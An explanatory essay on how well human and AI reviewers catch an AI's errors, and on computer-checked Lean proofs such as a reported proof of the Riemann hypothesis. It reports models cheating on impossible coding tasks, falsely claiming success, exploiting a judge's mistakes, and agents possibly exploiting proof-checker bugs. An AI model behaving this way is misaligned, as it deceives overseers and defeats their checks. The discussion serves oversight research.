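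Reviewers who caught 74% of the old model's errors catch only 35% of the new one's, so their past record greatly overstates how much protection they now provide. However, they also miss fewer errors in total. Training that only removes obvious errors makes reviewers less useful without making the team's results worse. The results get worse only if training also creates new errors that look convincing, for example by rewarding persuasive answers to questions the model can't solve. Bowkis and colleagues also consider this possible.

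Bowkis and colleagues' evidence from current models is inconclusive. When a coding task was impossible, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. But the researchers acknowledge that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch.

Experiments that train models using AI judges are more relevant. Carro and colleagues cite one in which models trained with a weaker judge became more accurate at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. In another, training through debate reduced reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting flaws in how a task is judged). Training can therefore teach a model to exploit a judge's mistakes, but how much it does so depends on the training method.

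Reviewers have such blind spots. In *Tampered ML* (2026), leading models compared pairs of research proposals that differed by one planted flaw. The models missed many of the flaws and favoured specific, conventional and openly described procedures, even when those procedures contained the flaw. A model trained on such reviews could learn to write flawed proposals in the favoured style. The reviewers were again AI systems, so the size of the effect with human reviewers is unknown.

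A direct test would train a model on the approval of non-experts, using tasks that experts can grade. At several points during training, experts would count the model's errors and how many of them the non-experts missed. If the number of missed errors rose, the stronger version of the argument would be right. Bowkis and colleagues propose suitable tasks, including solved research problems that are too recent to be in the model's training data.

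They also expect AI agents to make "alien mistakes" that a human researcher wouldn't make, such as giving a test file a name that reveals its purpose to the model under test. The earlier finding that a person catches more of a model's errors when the two tend to be wrong on different cases may not apply here. A nurse can judge the patient independently and compare answers, but a reviewer who only reads the model's work has no answer of their own to compare and may look only for familiar mistakes.

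A large volume of work can also hide errors. Suppose ten studies each have a 10% chance of being wrong about a model's safety. If their errors were independent, the chance that all ten were wrong would be one in 10 billion, but if the studies all rest on the same doubtful assumption, it could be close to 10%.

The errors discussed so far are unintentional. UK AISI points out in its alignment agenda that if a model could choose its errors, they would no longer occur at random, so chance would no longer protect against them.

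### A research programme on human error

UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* lists open questions about how to get reliable judgements from people who know less than the model they are judging. Researchers could study whether it helps to give more weight to confident judges, pool several people's ratings, let judges discuss a case first, or give them more time. They could also study which questions to ask a model, whether people ignore weaker AI assistants or follow them too readily, and whether people can tell which of two copies of a model is right when one criticises the other.

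The experiments above give partial answers. In the debates, weighted voting raised accuracy but discussion didn't. Even after researching each question for 20 minutes, people were slightly less accurate than they would have been by deferring to the model.

Most of these remedies could improve average accuracy while reducing it on the questions where it is already lowest. If three people are each right 60% of the time, independently of each other, a majority vote is right 65% of the time. But on a misleading question that only 40% of people get right, the majority is right 35% of the time. Pooling removes errors that differ from person to person but strengthens those that most people share, and training on human approval would tend to leave the shared errors in place. A study of pooling should therefore report results separately for the questions that most people got wrong.

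UK AISI is also looking for methods that work without knowing where people are wrong. One idea is to assume that people misjudge some unknown fraction of questions, then check whether those errors could reverse the conclusion. Suppose a conclusion depends on 100 small judgements, of which up to 5 may be wrong. If changing some set of 5 would reverse the conclusion, the system reports that it is uncertain. This method targets the worst case, but someone still has to estimate the fraction, and a conclusion that depends on a single judgement would always fail the test.

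UK AISI also wants more trials with human participants. In earlier trials at OpenAI, dishonest debaters could win by using ambiguous language or long arguments whose flaws were hard to locate. A common approach is to have non-experts work with a model and compare their results with an expert's. The institute warns that these methods may work unusually well on tasks that are easy for people to oversee, so success on them might not carry over to harder tasks.

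### Work that a computer can check

Some work doesn't depend on a person judging the model's argument. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A computer usually does the checking because it takes so many steps. Lean is a language for writing such proofs.

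On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read. The next day, Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Their certification rests on four checks:

1. Experts had carefully examined the formal statement of the hypothesis.
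2. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly that statement.
4. Several independent programs had accepted every step of the proof.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. Style and confidence don't affect the checking programs, so being persuasive doesn't help an invalid step pass. The programs also check every step, so a high average can't conceal a rare error.

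Human judgement is still necessary for the first check. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement means what people think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives the example of someone trying to write Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive integers when n is at least 3. The code looks right but states something false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove the false statement, so the mistake would come to light. A mistake that made the statement too easy to prove would be more dangerous, because Lean would accept the proof.

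People had settled the statement of the Riemann hypothesis before it was proved. More than a year before the proof existed, *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described the statement as part of Mathlib, the library of mathematics that Lean users maintain together. Other statements are much harder to check. A recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and the Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully.

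Readers also have to check which theorem the code proves. OpenAI released Lean code with 290 mathematics papers in October 2026, and in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume it did.

The checking program can itself have bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers during 2026, and that people began to worry an agent might exploit one instead of proving the theorem. Breitner had not seen an agent do this without being told to try. In response, Breitner wrote a checker formally proven never to accept a false proof, and the Lean community used it on the Riemann hypothesis.

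This kind of check requires a precise definition of success, which most decisions in human-AI teams don't have. Nobody can define in Lean what it means for a patient to need urgent help. But a program can still check parts of a decision. For example, it can confirm that a drug dose follows the hospital's formula for the patient's weight, which leaves the doctor to judge whether the patient should have the drug.
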